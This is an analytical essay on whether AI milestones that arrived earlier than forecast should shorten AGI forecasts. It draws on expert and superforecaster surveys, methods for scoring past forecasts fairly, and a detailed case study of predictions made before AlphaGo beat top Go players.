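# AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, and whether they should shorten AGI forecasts

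## What the early-milestone argument says and whom it answers

The early-milestone argument holds that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, should move earlier because AI has reached some milestones sooner than expected. For example, programs beat the best Go players, and later proved famous conjectures, years before experts had said they would. Critics use the argument to answer generalist forecasters, who work across many subjects without specialising in AI. These forecasters often look at technology as a whole, and they tend to put AGI late because most promised technologies arrive late or take decades to spread. AGI forecasts run from next year to well into the next century, and much of that spread comes from differences in which past cases forecasters use as a guide.

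### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to forecast from their outcomes. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) retells the origin of the idea from an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. About fifty years ago, he was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making with colleagues at the Hebrew University, and the work seemed to be going well. He then asked a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. According to Kahneman in McKinsey Quarterly, Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and the others had taken seven to ten years.

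If 60 percent of such teams finish, and none of them in under seven years, then the chance of a finished book within ten years is about 60 percent, and the chance of one within two years is close to zero. Kahneman calls this kind of figure the baseline prediction, which is the prediction one would make about a case knowing only its category. Many forecasters call it the base rate, though Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that people use that term loosely for several related ideas. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case, such as unusually quick authors.

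Because there has been no earlier AGI, its reference class has to consist of other things, and forecasters must choose which. AGI fits several descriptions. It is a technology that enthusiasts have promised and an AI capability whose arrival researchers have tried to predict. It would also be a transformation of the world economy, and perhaps the arrival of a more intelligent species. These descriptions lead to very different base rates. Past cases also fit several descriptions. AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion in 2016 was an AI milestone, a win at a board game with exact rules, and the product of a well-funded company. Whether it belongs in the same class as AGI depends on which of those features made it come early. There is no agreed rule for making these choices, but a forecaster can ask which features plausibly drive the outcome and try several classes to see how much the answer changes.

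### Superforecasters and the case for a late date

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with an unusually accurate record in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on prediction. The tournament questions were mostly geopolitical and economic, and most resolved soon; a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the horizon at zero to two years. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses that discussion and updating are essential to the method, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment is an interested party, but the superforecasters' short-range record is not really in dispute. It is much less clear whether their accuracy extends to AI or to events decades away, and Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, says the evidence for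 this is limited.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the main source for what superforecasters thought about AGI before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts, who worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Among their reasons, the teams noted that AI as an idea was about 75 years old and had attracted optimistic predictions throughout, perhaps the best known being Herbert Simon's from 1965. They also cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims and a general tendency of experts to expect too much too soon from their own field.

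Another reason is that the world usually changes slowly. Central power stations opened in the 1880s, for example, but electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, found this assumption of slow change among 11 AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who spent eight weeks in discussion with 11 people worried about the risk. Some sceptics added that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans even after AI could do most cognitive work. The worried group instead compared AI to the arrival of more intelligent species, which has often ended in the extinction of less intelligent ones.

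In that study, both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045. So when these sceptics predicted slow change, they were mostly describing what would happen after AI had reached that level of capability.

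Economic transformations are rarer still. Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year by 2100. No year in the modern record comes near that, so counting past years gives a base rate of zero. The superforecasters' median was 2.75%, not far above zero.

### The size of the gap

In one XPT question, forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Relying on his judgment avoided the need to define AGI. Superforecasters gave 1% for 2030, and AI specialists gave 9%. The table shows the longer-range medians that Hadshar reports, with answers from a survey that followed the tournament.

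| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

"Advanced AI" here means a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

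The 9% figure calls for caution because it is the median of five people's answers. The 2050 figures are better evidence that the groups disagreed, since 12 to 15 experts of all kinds and around 30 superforecasters answered. The incentives may also have discouraged unusual views. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded long-range answers partly for predicting what other participants would say.

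Superforecasters also held no single settled view, and small changes in wording moved their forecasts a good deal. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when asked directly in the follow-up survey. The standard in that survey was demanding, requiring either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. Even so, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

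### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

The largest surveys of AI researchers show the same sensitivity. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences about two end points. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

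In the 2023 survey, the median forecast date, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance, was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. One would expect the dates to be closer, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* presents such a difference as usual. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the later date. But according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the questions were about feasibility, so an occupation counts once machines could take it over, even if no employer has let them. Respondents may have pictured deployment anyway. Whatever the explanation, a 69-year gap between two near-synonyms is a reason not to rely heavily on any single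 date.

Definitions of AGI vary at least as much. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, a lower bar than HLMI's "every task". The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts, leaves physical work out of its definition. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

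On that definition, the old gap between superforecasters and experts has closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters in April and May 2026 gave a median year of 2047 and experts gave 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of AGI only by the later 2050s, if one draws a straight line between the points they gave.

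The argument now has to persuade everyone who expects AGI around mid-century, not just superforecasters. The gap between their forecasts and those of people who expect AGI soon is much wider than the gap between superforecasters and experts in the XPT ever was. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Some of those leaders, Sarma and colleagues note, expect AGI within one to four years. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That milestone is narrower than AGI. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working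 without AI.

### The argument and where it can fail

Set out in steps, the early-milestone argument runs as follows.

1. Experts gave dates for specific AI capabilities.
2. AI reached many of those capabilities much earlier than the dates given.
3. The cause is a general underestimate of how fast AI progresses.
4. Forecasts of AGI share that cause.
5. Therefore forecasters should move their AGI dates earlier.

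The cases behind the first two premises form a counter-reference class, a rival set of past cases offered to show that the usual set supports the wrong conclusion. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the most current evidence for the argument. Looking back over 18 months of forecasts, Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. In mathematics, the median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, had already called AI researchers' past estimates too pessimistic, but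 it is hardly independent of Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours.

Superforecasters had already considered this argument in 2022, when one XPT team wrote that progress in particular domains was often ahead of expert predictions, but that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". Whether they were right to discount the early milestones depends on the argument's premises.

The claim that many capabilities came early depends on who compiles the list. People easily remember striking successes and tend to forget capabilities that were forecast but have still not arrived. Less selective lists can give a different picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a set of benchmark forecasts with the results and judges the medians mostly good, with one clear underestimate of 20 percentage points on the Cybench test. That verdict is a little generous, because Epoch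 AI later revised another result upward to 72.6%, against a forecast of 60%. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

Even if the early arrivals are real and typical, they may not share a cause. Answers in mathematics and games can be checked quickly and easily, but the work in most jobs can't, so early success there might reflect something particular to checkable tasks. Todd's explanation of his own errors is more general. He had not known whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he had misread how benchmark scores climb. But he says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. If so, forecasters can correct this kind of error, and those who already have don't need to adjust their AGI forecasts for it.

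The step from milestones to AGI is the one I would expect a sceptic to resist hardest, and the definitions matter here.

If AGI means a set of capabilities, then early capabilities are at least the right kind of evidence. If it means machines replacing human labour throughout the economy, the slow spread of earlier technologies is more relevant. Todd agrees that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the record contains no underestimate of economic effects to correct. Accuracy on short-term questions may also not carry over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation in the XPT between such accuracy and people's views on risks by 2100. Those views were about catastrophe, however, so they bear only indirectly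 on AGI dates.

Someone who accepts every premise of the argument still has to ask how far forecasts have already been corrected. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. A forecaster who starts from 2047 and moves the date earlier because of milestones the surveyed researchers had already seen is counting the same evidence twice.

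## How to build a fair list of forecasts and outcomes

Anyone who wants to show that AI runs ahead of forecasts can find a dozen true examples, and so can anyone who wants to show the opposite. A fair test starts from the forecasts and follows every one of them to its outcome. The steps, in order, are:

1. Collect forecasts that someone dated and published before anyone knew the outcome.
2. Record who made each forecast and how the organisers chose those people.
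3. Take the test of arrival from the forecast's own wording.
4. Date each arrival by that test.
5. Keep every item on the original list, including pending milestones, which AI has not yet reached.

According to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, few scored forecasts in the public record run for more than about a year, whereas arguments about AGI need forecasts that run for a decade or more. Much of the discussion therefore relies on one source, the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 machine-learning researchers contacted for the survey replied. Each of the survey's 32 milestones was put to a random subset of those who replied, in one case only 24 people.

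### Whose forecast, and what kind

The mix of respondents can move a forecast date by decades. In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI, while those with one from North America gave 74 years. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply to the 2023 survey and expected HLMI sooner, so correcting this imbalance would have given an earlier date.

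Epoch AI scored benchmark forecasts from 421 people. Most joined through a newsletter or posts on X, and half of the group expected HLMI by 2030. Their success suggests that people who already expected fast progress could forecast benchmarks well, but it provides little evidence about AI researchers in general.

It also matters whether a forecast gives a median or the single most likely date. A researcher who tells a journalist that something is "ten years off" might mean either. The two can be far apart, because forecasts of arrival times usually have a long late tail. For example, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve drawn on a logarithmic time scale) with a median of 10 years and a spread of 1 peaks at 3.7 years, and the chance of arrival by then is only 16%. Scoring that peak as a median would make a sound forecaster look far too optimistic. Todd makes a similar point about *AI 2027*,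 a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, which described the course of events its authors thought most likely and so ran earlier than their medians.

Informal statements can still go on the list in a separate column, as Todd does with his own record. He judges that about three of the loose projections he published in March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of his five formal forecasts with stated intervals held, and the other two were much too slow.

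### When a milestone has arrived

The 2016 survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could carry it out within a year if it chose to. Forecasters therefore didn't have to guess what companies would want to build, but nobody outside the laboratories can directly check whether a task meets this definition. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) reasonably works around this by comparing the forecasts for five and a half years with what AI had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. The extra year allows for the time a laboratory would have needed to build the system.

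Levermore still expected to miss abilities that companies had not built or had kept private, so counting only public demonstrations tends to date milestones late and make AI progress look slower than it was. Crediting laboratories with whatever they could surely have done leaves much more to the scorer's opinion. Public demonstration is the safer rule, provided the scorer applies it to every item.

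Whether AI has reached a milestone often depends on small qualifications in the milestone's wording. The survey's Go milestone required a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played, which for the champion Lee Sedol was probably about 50,000. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. Shortening the milestone to "beat the best Go players" makes it look as if AI had reached it before the survey opened, when it was still pending.

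The mathematics item is also easy to score wrongly. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top journals, and to come up with the theorems too. A famous proof does not meet that test if a mathematician guided the work, and neither does a single proof that AI found alone. If a forecast is unclear about whether AI may have human help, the scorer can enter two dates, one for AI with help and one for AI alone.

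Even careful grading leaves much doubt about which milestones have been reached. The writer Scott Alexander graded all 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, but he marked two of them, speech transcription and rebuilding a scene from video, as reached in one table and unreached in the next. Levermore counted 10 arrivals but gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15, which is wide enough to fit either slow or fast progress.

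Milestones that AI had already reached when the forecast was made also cannot count as early arrivals, because there was no wait to measure. The 2022 survey repeated the old list in full, and its respondents expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, although Alexander dates that milestone to 2019. Answers like this suggest that many respondents had not followed the news outside their own specialism, or had taken the question to mean something harder.

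### Years early, arrival ratio and percentile

One of the 2016 milestones was a program that could write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting, given only a specification and some examples. The median forecast date was 2026, and Alexander dates the arrival to 2021. Three measures describe the miss:

- **Years early** is the forecast date minus the arrival date: 2026 − 2021 = 5 years.
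- **The arrival ratio** is the time taken divided by the time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast: 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5.
- **The percentile** is the probability that the forecast gave to arrival by the date on which the milestone in fact arrived. Researchers gave 10% for three years, 50% for ten and 90% for twenty. A straight line between the first two points puts five years at about the 21st percentile.

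The number of years by which a milestone arrived early is the easiest measure to understand, but it hides how large short-range errors are relative to the length of the forecast. Todd's rule of thumb for the leaders of AI companies is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a miss of at most a year, but an arrival ratio of up to 3. Ratios put forecasts of different lengths on one scale, but a scorer should average their logarithms, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are opposite errors of equal size, and their ordinary average of 1.25 wrongly suggests that milestones ran late.

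Only the percentile accounts for how unsure the forecasters were. By that measure, the Python milestone was early but not very surprising, since about one in five milestones should arrive that early if the forecasts are calibrated. Over a long list of calibrated forecasts, the percentiles are spread evenly, with a tenth of arrivals below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on.

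Percentiles need a whole distribution, but the survey collected only three points from each person. Levermore generally rounded down to the last point already passed, so he scored Python at 10% at the five-and-a-half-year mark, while a straight line between the points gives 24%. He warns that this rounding makes the experts look more conservative than they were.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, instead estimate the rate of progress, which they put at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* and later raised to about 75%. If the 65% pace continued, the arrival ratio would be about 1.5. This measure has the advantage of including targets that haven't been reached. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was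 about a fifth of what was predicted.

### How wording moves the forecast

All these measures assume that the forecasters had a definite date in mind, and the 2016 survey gives good reason to doubt it. The organisers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be after a given number of years. The answers should match, but according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, while those asked for a probability gave it only 30% within 40 years. These figures can be compared directly because a typing error made the probability question ask about 40 years instead of 50.

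The effect was still there in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that respondents who named probabilities implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who named dates.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers more. In 2016 the combined forecasts put HLMI in 2061 and FAOL in 2138, a wider gap than in the 2023 survey. Among respondents who named probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. The FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, including one that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue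 without major disruption.

Whether a milestone counts as early can also depend on its wording. The table shows two milestones from the 2016 survey: writing a good high-school history essay, which Alexander dates to 2023, and writing simple Python code, which he dates to 2021.

| Source of the median | Essay: years forecast | Essay: arrival ratio | Python: years forecast | Python: arrival ratio |
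|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who named a year | 7 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Respondents who named a probability | 20 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Combined forecast in the 2017 paper | 9.6 | 0.73 | 8.2 | 0.61 |

The essay milestone was reached either exactly on time or 13 years early. For the Python milestone, both groups of respondents gave 10 years, yet the combined forecast is 8.2 years because it comes from averaging curves fitted to each person's answers, not from taking the middle answer.

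The effect is large across the whole list. The median probabilities that respondents gave for ten years ahead add up to about 13 arrivals by mid-2026, while the answers from those who named years imply about 18. If 15 milestones had arrived by then, someone could correctly cite the survey to show either that AI had beaten the forecasts or that it had fallen short of them.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 answers and found that the choice of curve made little difference to the totals, though it badly distorted some individual forecasts. Pooling the task and occupation questions made a large difference, giving a median of 2073, between the published dates for HLMI and FAOL. He recommends quoting a range, in this case a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A scorer of past forecasts can do the same by giving the arrival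 ratio under each wording, and should at least use the same wording for every item.

### Why early arrivals dominate a young list

Suppose forecasters give each of 32 milestones the lognormal distribution described earlier, with a median of 10 years and a spread of 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the arrival time, so about two-thirds of the milestones should take between 3.7 and 27 years. Suppose also that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that milestones arrive as often as the forecasters said they would.

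The chance that a milestone has arrived within t years is Φ(ln(t/10)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For five years this is Φ(−0.69), or 24%, so about 8 of the 32 milestones would have arrived. All of these are early, because a milestone with a ten-year median cannot be late after five years.

| Years since the forecast | Expected arrivals out of 32 | Share of arrivals that were early | Median arrival ratio among arrivals |
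|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 100% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 66% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 29.3 | 55% | 0.90 |

A reviewer who checked after five years and looked only at the milestones reached by then would conclude that AI takes less than a third of the time experts expect, even though the forecasts contain no error. This bias fades slowly, and even after 20 years, twice the median, two-thirds of the milestones reached are early.

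*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions on which users of the forecasting site had predicted a date. Seven had resolved, six of them early, and five of those six had come before the 25th percentile of the forecast. The author recognised that the resolved questions were bound to be mostly those with short waits, and so checked how many of the 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by then.

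The simplest remedy is to compare the number of milestones that arrived with the number the forecasts implied. In the example, 8 arrivals after five years would match the forecasts, while 16 would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too slow. If the forecasts are right and the milestones are independent, the count would usually fall between 3 and 13. Levermore made this comparison for the 2016 survey. Rough probabilities for each item added up to about 9 arrivals by early 2023, and he counted 10. On his figures, the experts as a group were neither clearly too slow nor clearly too fast.

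A fuller remedy is to fit a model that includes the pending milestones, in which every milestone takes m times as long as forecast. A milestone that arrived after t years contributes the probability density at t, and a pending one contributes the probability of waiting longer than the time elapsed so far. The best estimate of m is the value that maximizes the product of these terms.

Matching the count alone gives a good idea of the result. If 12 of the 32 milestones had arrived within five years, m would be about 0.69, meaning that milestones were taking roughly 70% of the forecast time. The median arrival ratio among those 12 would be about 0.28, which greatly exaggerates how early milestones arrive because it leaves out the 20 still pending.

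If a forecast has a deadline, a scorer can also wait until it passes. The probabilities that researchers gave in 2016 for ten years ahead reached their deadline in mid-2026, so a scorer can now check each one against the outcome without correcting for pending items.

### Cherry-picking, remembered surprise and shared causes

Even a well-calibrated list includes some extreme misses. Of the 32 milestones in the example, the earliest would typically arrive after about a year and a half and the latest after about 65 years, though both were forecast to take ten. An advocate could accurately cite the first and a sceptic the second, but neither miss alone shows that the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

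Keeping the whole list prevents this, although the people who wrote the questions also chose which milestones to include. Eight of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey concern games, and only three need a robot. A list with those proportions reversed would test quite different AI abilities, and the same experts might well turn out to be more or less accurate on it.

Surprise that people report after a milestone is poor evidence that forecasts were wrong. Journalists called ChatGPT "shocking", but researchers who were surveyed in 2016 and named a year for AI to write a high-school essay had put it in 2023, which was almost exactly right. People seldom announce that they were not surprised, and surprised people can rarely say what date they would have forecast. The surprise may still be real. The blog Planned Obsolescence tried several ways of measuring it and concluded that progress in language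 models in 2022 and 2023 did surprise most experts. It advised experts to write down their forecasts for the next two years straight away.

Arrivals also come in clusters. Judges ruled that ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once, so a scorer who counts five early arrivals is counting one event five times. Benchmarks have the same problem, since Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. If the outcomes of any two milestones have a correlation of 0.2, a list of 32 carries about as much information on the overall rate as 4 or 5 independent ones (32 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.2) = 4.4). The argument that early milestones should shorten AGI forecasts depends on a shared cause, but a shared cause also means the list contains much less evidence than its length suggests.

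Grouping related items partly solves the problem, but it can change the result. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their scores by category, progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They prefer the grouped figure, but a scorer who chose the grouping after seeing both results would still be cherry-picking.

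## Go: the forecasts made before AlphaGo

Go is probably the best-known case of an AI milestone arriving early. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching about 200 million positions a second, but Go was harder for computers. A player has about 200 possible moves each turn, nearly ten times as many as in chess, so the tree of continuations grows much faster. A program also can't judge a position by counting pieces, because it first has to work out which stones are safe from capture.

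### What people predicted

*Notch one more for computers* quotes a New York Times article from two months after Deep Blue's win, which said it might be a hundred years, "maybe even longer", before a computer beat humans at Go.

Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, was much more optimistic. The best Go programs still lost to good human players, but Hsu wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years, using brute force as Deep Blue had. He argued that known ways of skipping hopeless lines of play would cut Go's search tree to about the size of chess's. Working out which stones were safe might still take up to a million steps for each final position, so he wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from each of three sources: better chips, running 480 of them together,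 and ten more years of hardware progress.

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* in early 2016 that he had been telling people since 1994 that a Go program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. We have only his own later account of this forecast, but he had little reason to invent one that was so badly wrong. Levy had a good record, having correctly predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. He expected Go to take longer because its masters often can't explain why one position is better than another, and he didn't see how programmers could build in knowledge that nobody could put into words.

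In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held a conference in San Francisco to mark Alan Turing's centenary. A moderator asked the audience for a show of hands on when computers would win at Go. In some retellings, none of 33 winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, expected a win within ten years. But according to ACM (2012), the audience numbered over 1,000, only about 30 of them laureates, and there seems to be no separate count of the laureates' hands.

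The question was also confusing. The moderator counted down by tens to ten years, and "50 years" could have meant either within 50 years or about 50 years from now. If it meant within 50, anyone with a hand up at 50 should already have raised it at 90, yet new hands went up at 50. People who expected a win in just under ten years may therefore have answered at "ten", and many others never raised a hand. When the moderator then asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man responded, to laughter, and cited progress in analysing facial expressions, which has little to do with Go. Ken Thompson, the co-inventor of Unix, had also just told the room how over-optimistic his colleagues had been about chess around 1980. (His own forecast for chess was 2011, 14 years too late.) The poll suggests that few people in the room expected a win soon, but it gives no median and can't be scored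 as a forecast by the laureates.

Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of its day. In March 2014, after a match the program played with a handicap in its favour, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz warned in his WIRED article, *The Mystery of Go* (2014), that even this estimate might be too optimistic.

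Two months after that article appeared, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, Go* that programs would "eventually" play as well as the human grand masters. They gave no date, so their forecast has no arrival ratio and doesn't show that AlphaGo surprised them.

### The matches and how AlphaGo played

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional player and the European champion, by five games to none, although Fan won two of their five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, by three games to none, according to computer-go.info.

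AlphaGo built on Monte Carlo tree search, which the leading Go programs already used. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain it, a program using this method tests a possible move by playing many games from it to the end, with random moves for both sides. If move A leads to a win in 73% of these games and move B in 54%, A looks better. The program then spends more time on the promising branches. Programmers don't have to define what makes a position good, but random games are a crude guide.

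DeepMind added two neural networks to guide the search better (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). The policy network suggests moves, so the search can ignore most of the 200 or so possible ones. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict the expert's choice 57% of the time, and then improved it by having versions of the network play each other. The value network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position, so the search can judge a position without playing every line to the end. AlphaGo then chooses the move that did best in the search.

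### How early the win was

The table gives the arrival ratio for each forecast, using the match that best fits its wording.

| Forecast | Made | Match | Years forecast | Years taken | Arrival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from 1994 | 1994 | Lee Sedol | 41 | 22 | 0.54 |
| Levy, as still held in 2014 | Early 2014 | Lee Sedol | 21 | 2 | 0.10 |
| New York Times | July 1997 | Lee Sedol | 100 | 18.6 | 0.19 |
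| Hsu | October 2007 | Lee Sedol | 10 (deadline) | 8.4 | 0.84 |
| Turing centenary, most raised hands | June 2012 | Lee Sedol | 10 or more | 3.7 | 0.37 or less |
| Coulom | March 2014 | Fan Hui | 10 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

Hsu gave a deadline, so his ratio of 0.84 means he was right, and he would still have been right if the test had been beating Ke Jie. Levy's ratio falls from 0.54 to 0.10 only because he kept the same date for twenty years. Coulom's forecast is the clearest miss, since he knew the field as well as anyone and was answering a fairly precise question. It was, however, an offhand reply to a journalist.

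DeepMind has presented AlphaGo's win as a surprise to experts in general. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still describes the win as coming "a decade before many experts thought possible". Neither account names the experts. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a February 2016 essay, that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go. About a year earlier, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long it would take a program to beat the best Go players, and Bowling had said five years at most. Experts disagreed, and people now mostly remember the forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

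### The trend in playing strength

Go programs had been improving fairly steadily for decades before AlphaGo, although a section of Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* is headed "Coming Out of Nowhere". Players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. One amateur rank, or dan, is worth about one stone.

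Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered several records of progress in computer Go. In a challenge that ran until 2000, programs played strong teenagers at decreasing handicaps and gained a little under a stone a year. The gains were uneven, with the record handicap falling from 17 stones to 13 in one year and not changing in another three. Later, the program Zen gained about one dan a year on a popular Go server, rising from 1-dan in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 (*Computers are very good at the game of Go*). One amateur who had bet $1,000 on the outcome beat a leading program 4–0 in 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012 (*Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*).

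*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, treats a top professional as equal to an amateur 9-dan, four stones above Zen. Another reasonable estimate puts the gap at just under five. If the trend of one stone a year continued from June 2012, a program would catch the best players between mid-2016 and mid-2017. Lee lost to AlphaGo in March 2016. The arrival ratio is roughly 0.75 to 0.9, which is close to on time given that rating systems differ by a stone or two.

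The right trend is easy to pick in hindsight, so a forecast made in advance is stronger evidence. Brundage reports one by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in four years. It took about five, an arrival ratio of 1.25, so AlphaGo arrived slightly later than he forecast.

Progress had slowed by 2014, as Schaeffer and colleagues noted. Programs still needed about four stones against a professional, the same as two years before. At the old rate of one stone a year, they would have caught up in 2018, so AlphaGo came about two years earlier than that trend implied. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied a gain of 0.4 stones a year, which was less than half the historical rate but not absurd after two slow years.

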